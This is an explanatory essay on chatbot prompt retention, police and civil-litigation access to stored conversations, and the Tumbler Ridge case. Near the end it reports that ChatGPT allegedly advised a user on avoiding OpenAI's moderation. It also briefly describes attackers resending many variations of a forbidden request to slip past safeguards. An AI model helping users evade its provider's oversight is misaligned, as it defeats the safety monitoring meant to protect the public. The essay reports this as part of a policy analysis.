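Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the replies after processing them. For developers who use OpenAI's API without such a contract, OpenAI normally keeps an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. The log can include prompts, replies and classifier results.

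Customers have to apply, and OpenAI and Anthropic decide case by case. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account can't get such a contract, so her closest option is a temporary chat.

Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the text they scored. OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some API features, such as uploaded files, store data until somebody deletes it, regardless of the contract's terms on logs. After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

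The contract binds only the provider. The developer of a writing app built on OpenAI's API could still store every question the novelist asks.

### Extra retention for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. It now requires at least 30 days of storage for these models, which its *Covered Models* defines as substantially more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. The list began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and now extends to version 5.2 of each. The rule changed nothing for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

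Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one will work, and that a system can't detect this pattern without keeping the earlier attempts. Its other examples are espionage and extortion campaigns. In return for keeping the text, Anthropic limited access to it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open it, generally after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

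Many businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its own frontier models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking data that the customer controls.

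Anthropic announced a similar arrangement about two weeks later. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software examines a moving window of recent traffic. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Willing's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default and a business that does not qualify must still accept it.

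These designs weaken one part of the case for retention. Anthropic still argues that finding slow misuse requires stored data, but it now accepts that someone other than the provider can hold it. A bank has the servers and security staff to do this, but the novelist does not. A criminal business misusing the model would also receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers running on all traffic, which should catch some of this misuse.

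### What evidence supports a given length?

The safety case for keeping prompts has three parts, and they point to different periods.

Slow campaigns are the best argument for storing everyone's messages, because nobody knows in advance which accounts will matter. The published cases mostly unfolded over weeks. The user behind the Takaichi smear campaign came back after about two weeks, and the bird flu researcher's exchanges with Claude lasted several weeks. Automated misuse could be faster, since a program could send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request in an afternoon. Espionage may well take longer, but Anthropic gives no figures on how long such campaigns last or how much message history its software needs to detect one.

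Anthropic also wants to detect stolen passwords, which let criminals use a legitimate company's account. A sudden change in the number of requests or the country they come from might reveal the theft. Noticing such a change would require a record of past activity, but not necessarily the text of old prompts.

Recognising repeat offenders justifies keeping much less material, but for longer. To spot a scammer who returns under a new name, a provider needs the details of the banned account and perhaps the messages that led to the ban, but not everyone else's old conversations. Anthropic's policy of keeping flagged chats for two years is therefore easier to defend than keeping all chats that long would be, although some chats will be flagged by mistake, so innocent people's conversations will be kept too.

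The seven-year period for safety scores is harder to justify. A score reveals less than a conversation, which is a reason to keep it longer. But Anthropic may delete the conversation after two years and keep the score for another five. If a classifier wrongly marked the novelist's chat as a plan to poison someone, she could be disputing the score in 2031 with no text left to show what she had asked.

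*Investigation after an attack* sets no natural limit on how long to keep prompts. A killer may have asked his first question a week before the crime or three years before, so somebody can always argue that one more year of records would have helped. Old messages may help investigators identify an accomplice or a second target, but the same reasoning would justify keeping a record of every library loan, which many libraries have decided against.

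The 30-day period looks more like an industry habit than the result of measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic use it. In May 2024, Mistral AI also began keeping API text for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for three days and also cites protection of the public as a purpose. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Google misses misuse that OpenAI would catch, whether it learns enough from the rest of a user's Google account to manage with a shorter period, or whether 30 days is longer than necessary.

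Companies could test how long they need to keep prompts without collecting any new data. A provider could take a few hundred confirmed cases of misuse and rerun its detection software on only the last three days of messages, then the last ten, 30 and 90. If ten days caught nearly as many offenders as 90, the provider would have little reason to store unflagged text for longer. If the number kept rising, it would have much better grounds for its policy than it has published so far. The test would miss offenders the company never caught, but it would still be a much better way to set a limit than choosing a round number.

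### How Europe dealt with search logs

European regulators asked search companies a similar question almost twenty years ago. Until 2007 Google kept its search logs indefinitely, with the internet address and the cookie (a small identifying file in the user's browser) attached to each query. That March it said it would anonymise logs after 18 to 24 months. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked Google to justify that period, and in June Google settled on 18 months. It said it needed the logs to improve search, fight fraud and protect its systems.

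In April 2008 the working party found no basis for keeping search data beyond six months unless a company could show it was strictly necessary. Google then cut the time it kept full internet addresses to nine months, but it removed only part of each address after that and still kept cookie data for 18 months. Yahoo set the shortest period, keeping most of its search logs for 90 days, with up to six months for fraud and security. Microsoft agreed in 2010 to delete addresses after six months.

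Companies that had presented long retention as necessary shortened it considerably once somebody pressed them for reasons. Yahoo's exception is also a useful model because it gave security data a separate retention period instead of letting security needs set the period for all data. But the cuts were voluntary, and in 2011 Yahoo returned to 18 months, citing competition and its wish to offer more personalised services. Companies can reverse voluntary cuts when the data becomes more valuable, and conversations are very valuable to companies that train AI.

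### The rulings on phone records

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a 2006 directive that required telephone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The directive did not cover what people said. The court objected that it covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to serious crime, and that it set the range of storage periods without objective criteria or any distinction between more and less useful data.

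Sweden and Britain kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the court held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of these records, even to fight serious crime. Governments could instead require targeted retention, limited, for example, to certain people or places.

The court later allowed several exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable, provided a court or independent body can review the order. It also allowed general retention of the internet addresses from which people connect, and orders to quickly preserve particular records once an investigation begins. But in *SpaceNet* (2022) the court rejected a German law that required blanket retention, even though companies had to keep location data for only four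 weeks and other records for ten weeks.

These judgments limit what governments may compel companies to store, so they do not forbid OpenAI or Anthropic to keep prompts for 30 days under their own policies. A defender of monitoring can add that AI providers are watching for abuse of their own products, whereas telephone companies stored records only for the police. But the European records contained no content, and a month of prompts reveals far more than a month of dialled numbers. The court's demand for objective criteria therefore seems at least as reasonable for prompts.

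The binding rule for providers is in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Under its storage-limitation principle, a company may keep data that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, with some room for research, statistics and public archives. The law sets no number of days, but the company must be able to show that it complies. It must also tell people how long it will keep their data or, if it can't, the criteria it uses to decide.

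OpenAI's European policy lists such criteria, including the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from unauthorised disclosure. The list may satisfy the law, but a banned user can learn almost nothing from it about when OpenAI will delete her chats. Because necessity depends on purpose, the principle also supports setting a separate period for each of the three purposes. A user may want to keep her history, but that doesn't mean a reviewer needs access to it.

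### What is exposed on a given day

For someone who writes ten prompts every day, the table shows how many a thief, a curious employee or an investigator with a valid demand could find in storage, depending on the retention period and how long the person has used the service.

| Retention period | After one month | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300 | 300 | 300 |
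| Two years | 300 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Indefinite | 300 | 7,300 | 36,500 |

At ten prompts a day and 50 words a prompt, a person writes 15,000 words in 30 days, the length of a long short story. Two years comes to 365,000 words, about four novels, and ten years to 1.8 million. Including the replies would probably multiply each figure several times. Under a fixed retention period, the stored total stops growing once the period has passed, while under indefinite retention it grows for as long as the person keeps writing prompts. The bottom row of the table applies to a ChatGPT user who never deletes anything.

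The retention period also determines whether a particular question is still on record. If the novelist's husband dies two and a half years after she asked about poisons, her question will have been deleted under either fixed period, but not under indefinite retention. Companies cannot guarantee that they will delete chats on schedule, since a court order made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted.

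A provider could keep everything for 30 days and only flagged conversations for two years. Suppose its software wrongly flags one prompt in 1,000, and each day's ten prompts form one conversation. Over two years, the software would flag about seven of this person's conversations, or 70 prompts. Including the 300 prompts from the latest month, the provider would be storing about 370, roughly a twentieth of what it would have if it kept everything for two years.

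The software would flag the novelist more often than the average user because she writes about killing people. If it flagged one in ten of her conversations, about 730 old prompts would remain, all from the conversations that looked most like planning a murder. Her chats about chapter endings and police ranks, which would explain the flagged ones, would be deleted after a month. A provider could avoid most of this by deleting a flagged conversation and its score once a reviewer had cleared it.

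## Can police and litigants obtain stored prompts?

Police and litigants can both obtain stored prompts, and in the United States litigants have obtained far more. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI gave government agencies the contents of 84 accounts. It has since given lawyers in a copyright case access to 20 million conversations from people who were not involved in the dispute, with names removed.

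### What police have to show

Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January, American investigators can get non-content data, such as a user's name, e-mail address and payment details, with a subpoena. They need a warrant or its equivalent to get content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT answered. For either kind of data, they must identify the account unambiguously, describe the records they want and state the period those records cover.

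An investigator can have a user's records preserved without going to a judge. If she sends a valid preservation request, OpenAI will keep the user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if she asks again. Christakis points out that such requests quietly override both deletion and temporary chats. A user who deletes a conversation after the request arrives no longer sees it, but the investigator can still get a warrant for it up to six months later.

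OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as a danger to someone. A user who is notified in time can ask a judge to block the demand for their data. But investigators can often get an order that forbids the company from telling anyone, and OpenAI's published figures don't show how many users it was free to notify.

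OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires an order authorised by an Irish judge even for non-content data, such as the name on an account, and police from other countries usually have to work through the Irish authorities. A detective in Lyon may therefore face more obstacles to getting that name than one in Chicago.

OpenAI reports how many requests it received between July and December 2025 and how often it disclosed anything. For the first half of 2026, its transparency page gives only the number of requests.

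| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Between the two periods, content requests nearly doubled and non-content requests nearly tripled. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024. The company received about eleven times as many in the first half of 2026. The number is still tiny for a service with more than a billion users. In the first half of 2025, Google received 28,622 subpoenas and Meta received 14,520, according to EFF. Chatbots hold material at least as revealing as a search history, so the gap probably reflects investigators' habits more than a lack of interest.

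The figures also suggest that police were not yet making bulk demands for conversations. If each of the 62 successful content requests covered at least one account, the broadest covered at most 23. The table leaves out national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in wide ranges. The range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the actual number could have been anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of ordinary content requests.

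### A warrant that started from prompts

In October 2025, Forbes published the first report of a federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). Homeland Security agents had been trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to his alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The agents obtained a warrant for the name, address and payment details behind the account in which those exact words appeared, along with its other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet in response. The government has since arrested a suspect.

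The demand for the man's identity resembles the hypothetical baseball book in *Tattered Cover*, the Colorado bookshop case. The agents already knew what he had typed and wanted to know who he was, so this demand gave ordinary users little reason to fear asking about the same subjects. The demand for his other conversations is different because the agents wanted to read what he had asked. Under the booksellers' test, a judge would have considered that demand separately.

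Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, thinks the warrant was properly limited. A particular prompt followed by particular long replies almost certainly points to one account, while a search for an address may not. She worries more about what she calls reverse prompt warrants, which would demand the identity of everyone who asked about a subject. These would be the chatbot version of the keyword warrants police have served on Google.

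OpenAI's rule that a request must unambiguously identify the account should exclude most reverse prompt warrants, if the company keeps to it. The technical obstacles are harder to judge. In its copyright litigation, OpenAI (2025) told a court that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, and that finding every mention of a phrase would mean decompressing billions of them. Yet it apparently found the Maine suspect's account from a few passages of text. Perhaps recent conversations are easier to search than old ones.

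Police use of these warrants could grow quickly once a company starts to comply. Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that after Google began answering geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. A former federal prosecutor quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) expects many more warrants like the one in Maine.

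Other providers may require less legal process than OpenAI. The FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. But under its policy, xAI requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", without specifying which of these an investigator needs to read a conversation.

### The New York Times orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper alleges that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training models on its articles and that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles in its replies. To prove the second claim, the newspaper's lawyers needed to see ChatGPT's replies to users. Other newspapers and a group of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is now hearing all the cases together.

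The first major order concerned chats that users had deleted. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's later order recounts that OpenAI told her in January 2025 it was reluctant to accept a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025)). But on 13 May she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected free users, most paying users, and API customers without a zero-data-retention contract, but not large businesses or universities on its Enterprise and Edu plans.

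District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order that June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably did, but people also delete chats about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and the order made OpenAI keep those too.

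OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and both sides recorded the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). In October OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of April-to-September data, stored separately from its other records, because the Times still wanted it. Someone who deleted a conversation that summer, relying on the company's promise to erase it within 30 days, could not be sure it had been erased.

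The second dispute was over which conversations the newspapers' lawyers could read. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says that the sample was random and came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

In October 2025 OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagreed about what their agreement required. OpenAI wanted to search the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and hand over only the matches. For the rest, it offered labels that describe how people used ChatGPT without showing what they wrote. The plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. They and their expert had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations involved their work, which would be 200 to 1,200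 of the 20 million.

Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample that November and declined to reconsider in December. She reasoned that the other conversations bear on fair use, OpenAI's main defence, because they may show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers. It is reasonable to let the plaintiffs read some unrelated conversations, since they could fairly object to trusting labels made by the company they are suing, but this does not justify giving them nearly 20 million. With a random 10,000, they could have estimated the share of conversations about the news to within about one percentage point.

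Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users have sincere privacy interests, but thought three safeguards protected them: the smaller sample of 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the lawyers may use the material. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

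The distinction is real, since a person on a tapped phone does not know anyone else is listening. But it shows only that users chose to tell OpenAI, and on Nissenbaum's theory that choice does not make their words available to everyone else. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about people who had turned on Google's location history. That ruling concerned government searches and does not govern evidence in a civil lawsuit, but it makes Stein's emphasis on voluntariness look weaker.

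Removing names also gives only limited protection. OpenAI told Stein that its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but is not designed to remove private facts that do not identify anyone. A chat about someone's debts or immigration status would stay mostly intact, and such facts can sometimes identify a person, as they did in AOL's search logs. However, the Times's lawyers and consultants have no evident reason to try to identify anyone, and the chats, unlike AOL's logs, are not on the public web. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs.

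OpenAI complied with the order, under controls meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying conversations that are not directly relevant, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million more logs, bringing the total across the two orders to 108 million conversations. ChatGPT had generated the additional logs before OpenAI added a filter to stop it from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered" and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement meeting.

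Twenty years earlier, in *Gonzales v. Google*, a federal judge had refused to let the Justice Department see 5,000 search queries with no names attached. Google, however, was a bystander whose data the government wanted for a study, whereas OpenAI is the defendant, and the logs record what its product did. A company shouldn't be able to use its customers' privacy to hide its own conduct. But in both cases the customers had no part in the lawsuit and no practical chance to object, and the only party arguing for them had its own reasons to keep the logs out of court.

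Judges did not have to order this much, and one company's agreement to hand over records became an argument for making another do the same. Anthropic had agreed to provide a sample of five million records in a lawsuit by music publishers, and Wang asked why that case was not instructive. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy.

### Asking a chatbot about one's own case

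A conversation can also reach a courtroom without any help from the provider. When the FBI arrested Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, agents searched his home and seized devices and documents, including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence, and he later gave them to his lawyers.

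Heppner's lawyers argued that prosecutors could not read the documents. They relied on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected both arguments in what seemed to be the first decision on the question in the country.

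Judge Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege. He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy said the company collected prompts and replies, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It was a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by passing them to his lawyers afterwards. The work-product argument also failed, because he had acted on his own.

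It is hard to argue that a conversation with Claude is a conversation with a lawyer. The point about confidentiality is more troubling, because many e-mail and cloud storage companies that lawyers use every day also reserve the right to disclose data in response to legal demands. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he gave up the privilege for that too. Suppose the novelist's husband dies, the police question her, and she pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot because she can't follow it. By this reasoning, the prosecutor may be able to obtain the letter's contents.

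Rakoff supported his view of confidentiality by citing Stein's order in the copyright case, issued six weeks earlier, for the idea that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily gave to a chatbot company. Stein was deciding what newspapers' lawyers could read under a protective order, with the names removed, while Rakoff applied the idea to a named defendant facing prison.

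The law remains unsettled after the decision. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot could count as a lawyer's assistant if the lawyer had told the client to use it. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected work product that a litigant had prepared with AI. Christakis regards the work-product question as unsettled, but thinks it is clearer that no privilege covers the records a provider holds.

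### The Tumbler Ridge logs and the Stored Communications Act

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations are evidence in negligence lawsuits that survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia brought against OpenAI. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep the conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reason for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in court records, especially since journalists had already published many of the exchanges. She set the release for 8 December but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives.

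OpenAI had also invoked the Stored Communications Act, and Corley held that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. This holding is narrower than a ruling that the act does not apply, but it casts doubt on the main federal statute that people have assumed protects stored prompts.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with e-mail and rented computing in mind. It limits when a company may disclose its customers' communications and sets out what investigators must present to obtain them. It covers companies that let people send and receive electronic communications and companies that store or process data for the public.

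Pfefferkorn argues that AI providers belong in at least one of these groups. She notes that for more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a visitor's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no person is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents, which the statute defines as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. That definition fits a prompt and its reply very well, and it should also fit a safety score, since a label such as "planning violence" describes what someone wrote. The agents in the Maine case cited the act in their warrant application, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may just have copied the wording from an old one. OpenAI's policy also cites the act as the basis for preservation requests.

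The opposing case depends on whether a chatbot provider is a carrier or an addressee. The act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and if a user is writing *to* OpenAI's system, OpenAI might be that recipient. The rules for storage companies also protect contents only where the provider is not allowed to use them for anything beyond storage and processing. A provider that trains models on its users' chats might not meet that condition.

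OpenAI did not always rely on the act. Its December 2025 brief against handing over the 20 million conversations does not list the act among its authorities, although courts have generally read it as forbidding providers to give contents to civil litigants. OpenAI may have had sound tactical reasons for leaving it out, such as its promise to remove names first, but the omission makes it harder for the company to argue that the act clearly protects users.

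The table sets out what changes if the act does not cover chatbots.

| Situation | If the act applies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Police want to read a user's chats | They generally need a warrant | They can try a subpoena, and a court must decide whether the Fourth Amendment requires more |
| A spouse or employer in a lawsuit subpoenas the provider for a user's chats | The provider must generally refuse, so they have to ask the user | A judge applies the ordinary rules on relevance and burden |
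| The provider wants to give chats to someone voluntarily | It may do so only under listed exceptions, such as emergencies or the user's consent | Its own promises, contracts and other privacy laws are the only limits |
| Police want the provider to keep the demand secret from the user | A judge can order this under the act | Police need some other legal basis |

The first row simplifies the law. As written, the act allows police to get some stored contents with a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. Technology companies began requiring warrants after a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment protects e-mail stored with a provider. Whether the Fourth Amendment also protects prompts depends on how far courts extend *Chatrie* and cut back the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for what they tell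 a business.

Without the act, OpenAI's insistence on a warrant would largely be company policy. OpenAI could drop it, and a company that wanted to keep it would need some other ground for resisting a valid grand jury subpoena. The change in civil lawsuits could affect more people, since far more people get divorced than become suspects in a federal investigation. A husband's lawyer could subpoena OpenAI for three years of his wife's conversations, and the company would have to decide whether fighting the subpoena was worth the money.

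Corley is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow her decision. The case was also unusual because the user was dead, nobody had claimed a privacy interest, and the plaintiffs wanted the logs published.

### Privilege, warrants or a confidentiality statute

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman proposed an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. People tell chatbots the things they tell doctors, many because they can't afford a doctor. If they didn't mention a suicidal thought because they feared the chat could be used in court, the harm could be serious.

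In *Against an AI Privilege*, a Harvard *JOLT Digest* essay on which Rakoff relied, Robbins replies that the law protects relationships, not functions. The recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, communications made for a defined purpose, and a public interest strong enough to justify losing evidence. A chatbot provider has no licence to lose and can rewrite its privacy policy. Robbins also expects abuse, since a company could run an embarrassing document through a chatbot and then call it privileged. His main objection is that the privilege would mostly shield providers from scrutiny.

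The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits make that last objection hard to dismiss, because the plaintiffs' case depends on what ChatGPT told the shooter, and a broad privilege could have kept this from the court. Robbins is also right that nobody has shown that people need a privilege to speak freely, but this objection is weaker because hardly anyone has tried to find out. His complaint that providers lack professional duties is partly an argument for imposing some.

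A privilege keeps evidence out of a trial, but it wouldn't prevent most of the exposure that prompts create, such as a provider storing a conversation for years or letting staff read it.

EFF and Pfefferkorn put more weight on what companies can do now. EFF has urged chatbot companies to require a warrant before handing over conversations and to refuse bulk demands. In a February 2026 open letter to technology companies generally, it also asked them to make the Department of Homeland Security go to court before they obey its administrative subpoenas, which no judge has approved. If a company refuses, the agency must drop the subpoena or persuade a judge to enforce it.

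Investigators can object that going through the courts takes time, during which a child may be suffering. The emergency exception partly answers this objection. A more basic weakness of requiring warrants is that users have to depend on companies whose interests only sometimes match theirs. Solow-Niederman (2026) observes in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* that an AI company may invoke its users' privacy in court even when it has violated other people's privacy by collecting training data from the web. Requiring warrants also does nothing about civil lawsuits, which led to the largest disclosure. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* suggested that the dispute might never have arisen if OpenAI had collected less data and kept it for a shorter time.

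Robbins, the critic of the privilege, makes the proposal closest to reader-privacy law. He wants legislatures to make sensitive AI conversations confidential, with short default retention periods, limits on the provider's own use, independent audits, and access only under a judge's supervision. Libraries already work under a similar combination of deletion, confidentiality laws, and disclosure through the courts. No state gives library records protection as strong as attorney-client privilege.

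A state could extend the protections of California's Reader Privacy Act from book services to services that answer questions. The act requires a compelling interest in obtaining the information and no less intrusive means of getting it.

Under such a rule, the Maine agents would probably still have obtained the name behind the account, but they would have had to justify reading the man's other conversations. The families in the Tumbler Ridge case could show that nothing else would prove what ChatGPT had said. The New York Times could have obtained the few hundred conversations that involved its articles, and a modest random sample of the rest, but it would have struggled to show why it needed 20 million. The rule would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI found his conversations in his house.

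## When should an AI company tell the police about a user?

An AI company should report a user to the police when staff who have read the conversation in context believe the user may really hurt someone, even if the user has not said when. American law mostly leaves this judgement to the company. The company makes such a report before the police have asked for anything, so no judge has weighed the evidence, and the user may first learn of the report when officers arrive.

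Much of the current debate concerns a ChatGPT user in British Columbia whom OpenAI banned in June 2025 but did not refer to the police. Eight months later, she carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

Over several days that June, the user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence. The company banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

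The user was 17. Police had been to her home several times because of her mental health, most recently that spring, but OpenAI's reviewers probably did not know this.

The decision is defensible under the rule the reviewers were applying, since the attack was eight months away and so probably not imminent in June. The rule itself is easier to criticise. Police need an imminent threat to justify breaking down a door, but without one they can still talk to a family or find out who in a house owns guns, and that work is most useful well before an attack.

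After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, so it made no second decision about her before then.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself.

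Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The best reason to think it would have is that the police could have combined the messages with what they already knew. In the previous two years, they had taken guns from the home, then returned them after the owner petitioned. A relative said the guns came back about a month before the attack. A report from OpenAI might have led someone to oppose their return. But it is not clear that she used those guns, and officers who already knew about her illness might have filed the report away and done nothing more.

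### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answer

Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty people who were at the shooting also sued in September, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They accuse the company of failing to tell the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. British Columbia sued on 21 September. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

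The two sides disagree about who made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it.

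This dispute matters for policy as well as damages. If the plaintiffs are right, trained reviewers recognised the danger and their superiors ignored them, so looser criteria alone would not have helped. A company could avoid this problem by letting its investigators refer users to the police without executives' approval. If OpenAI is right, the criteria were the main problem.

Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September, OpenAI argued that British Columbia's courts should hear the lawsuits because they raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Eby had already accused the company of walking away from mediation (The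 Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. The full text of that motion became public on 7 December 2026, a few days after the judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After several cautious replies in autumn 2025, the shooter wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90%. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation.

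OpenAI cites the refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. But 1,800 refusals to one person is also a striking pattern, and providers justify storing conversations partly by saying they need to find patterns. The totals do not show how many refusals came after the ban. If many did, the second account produced many warning signs that nobody followed up.

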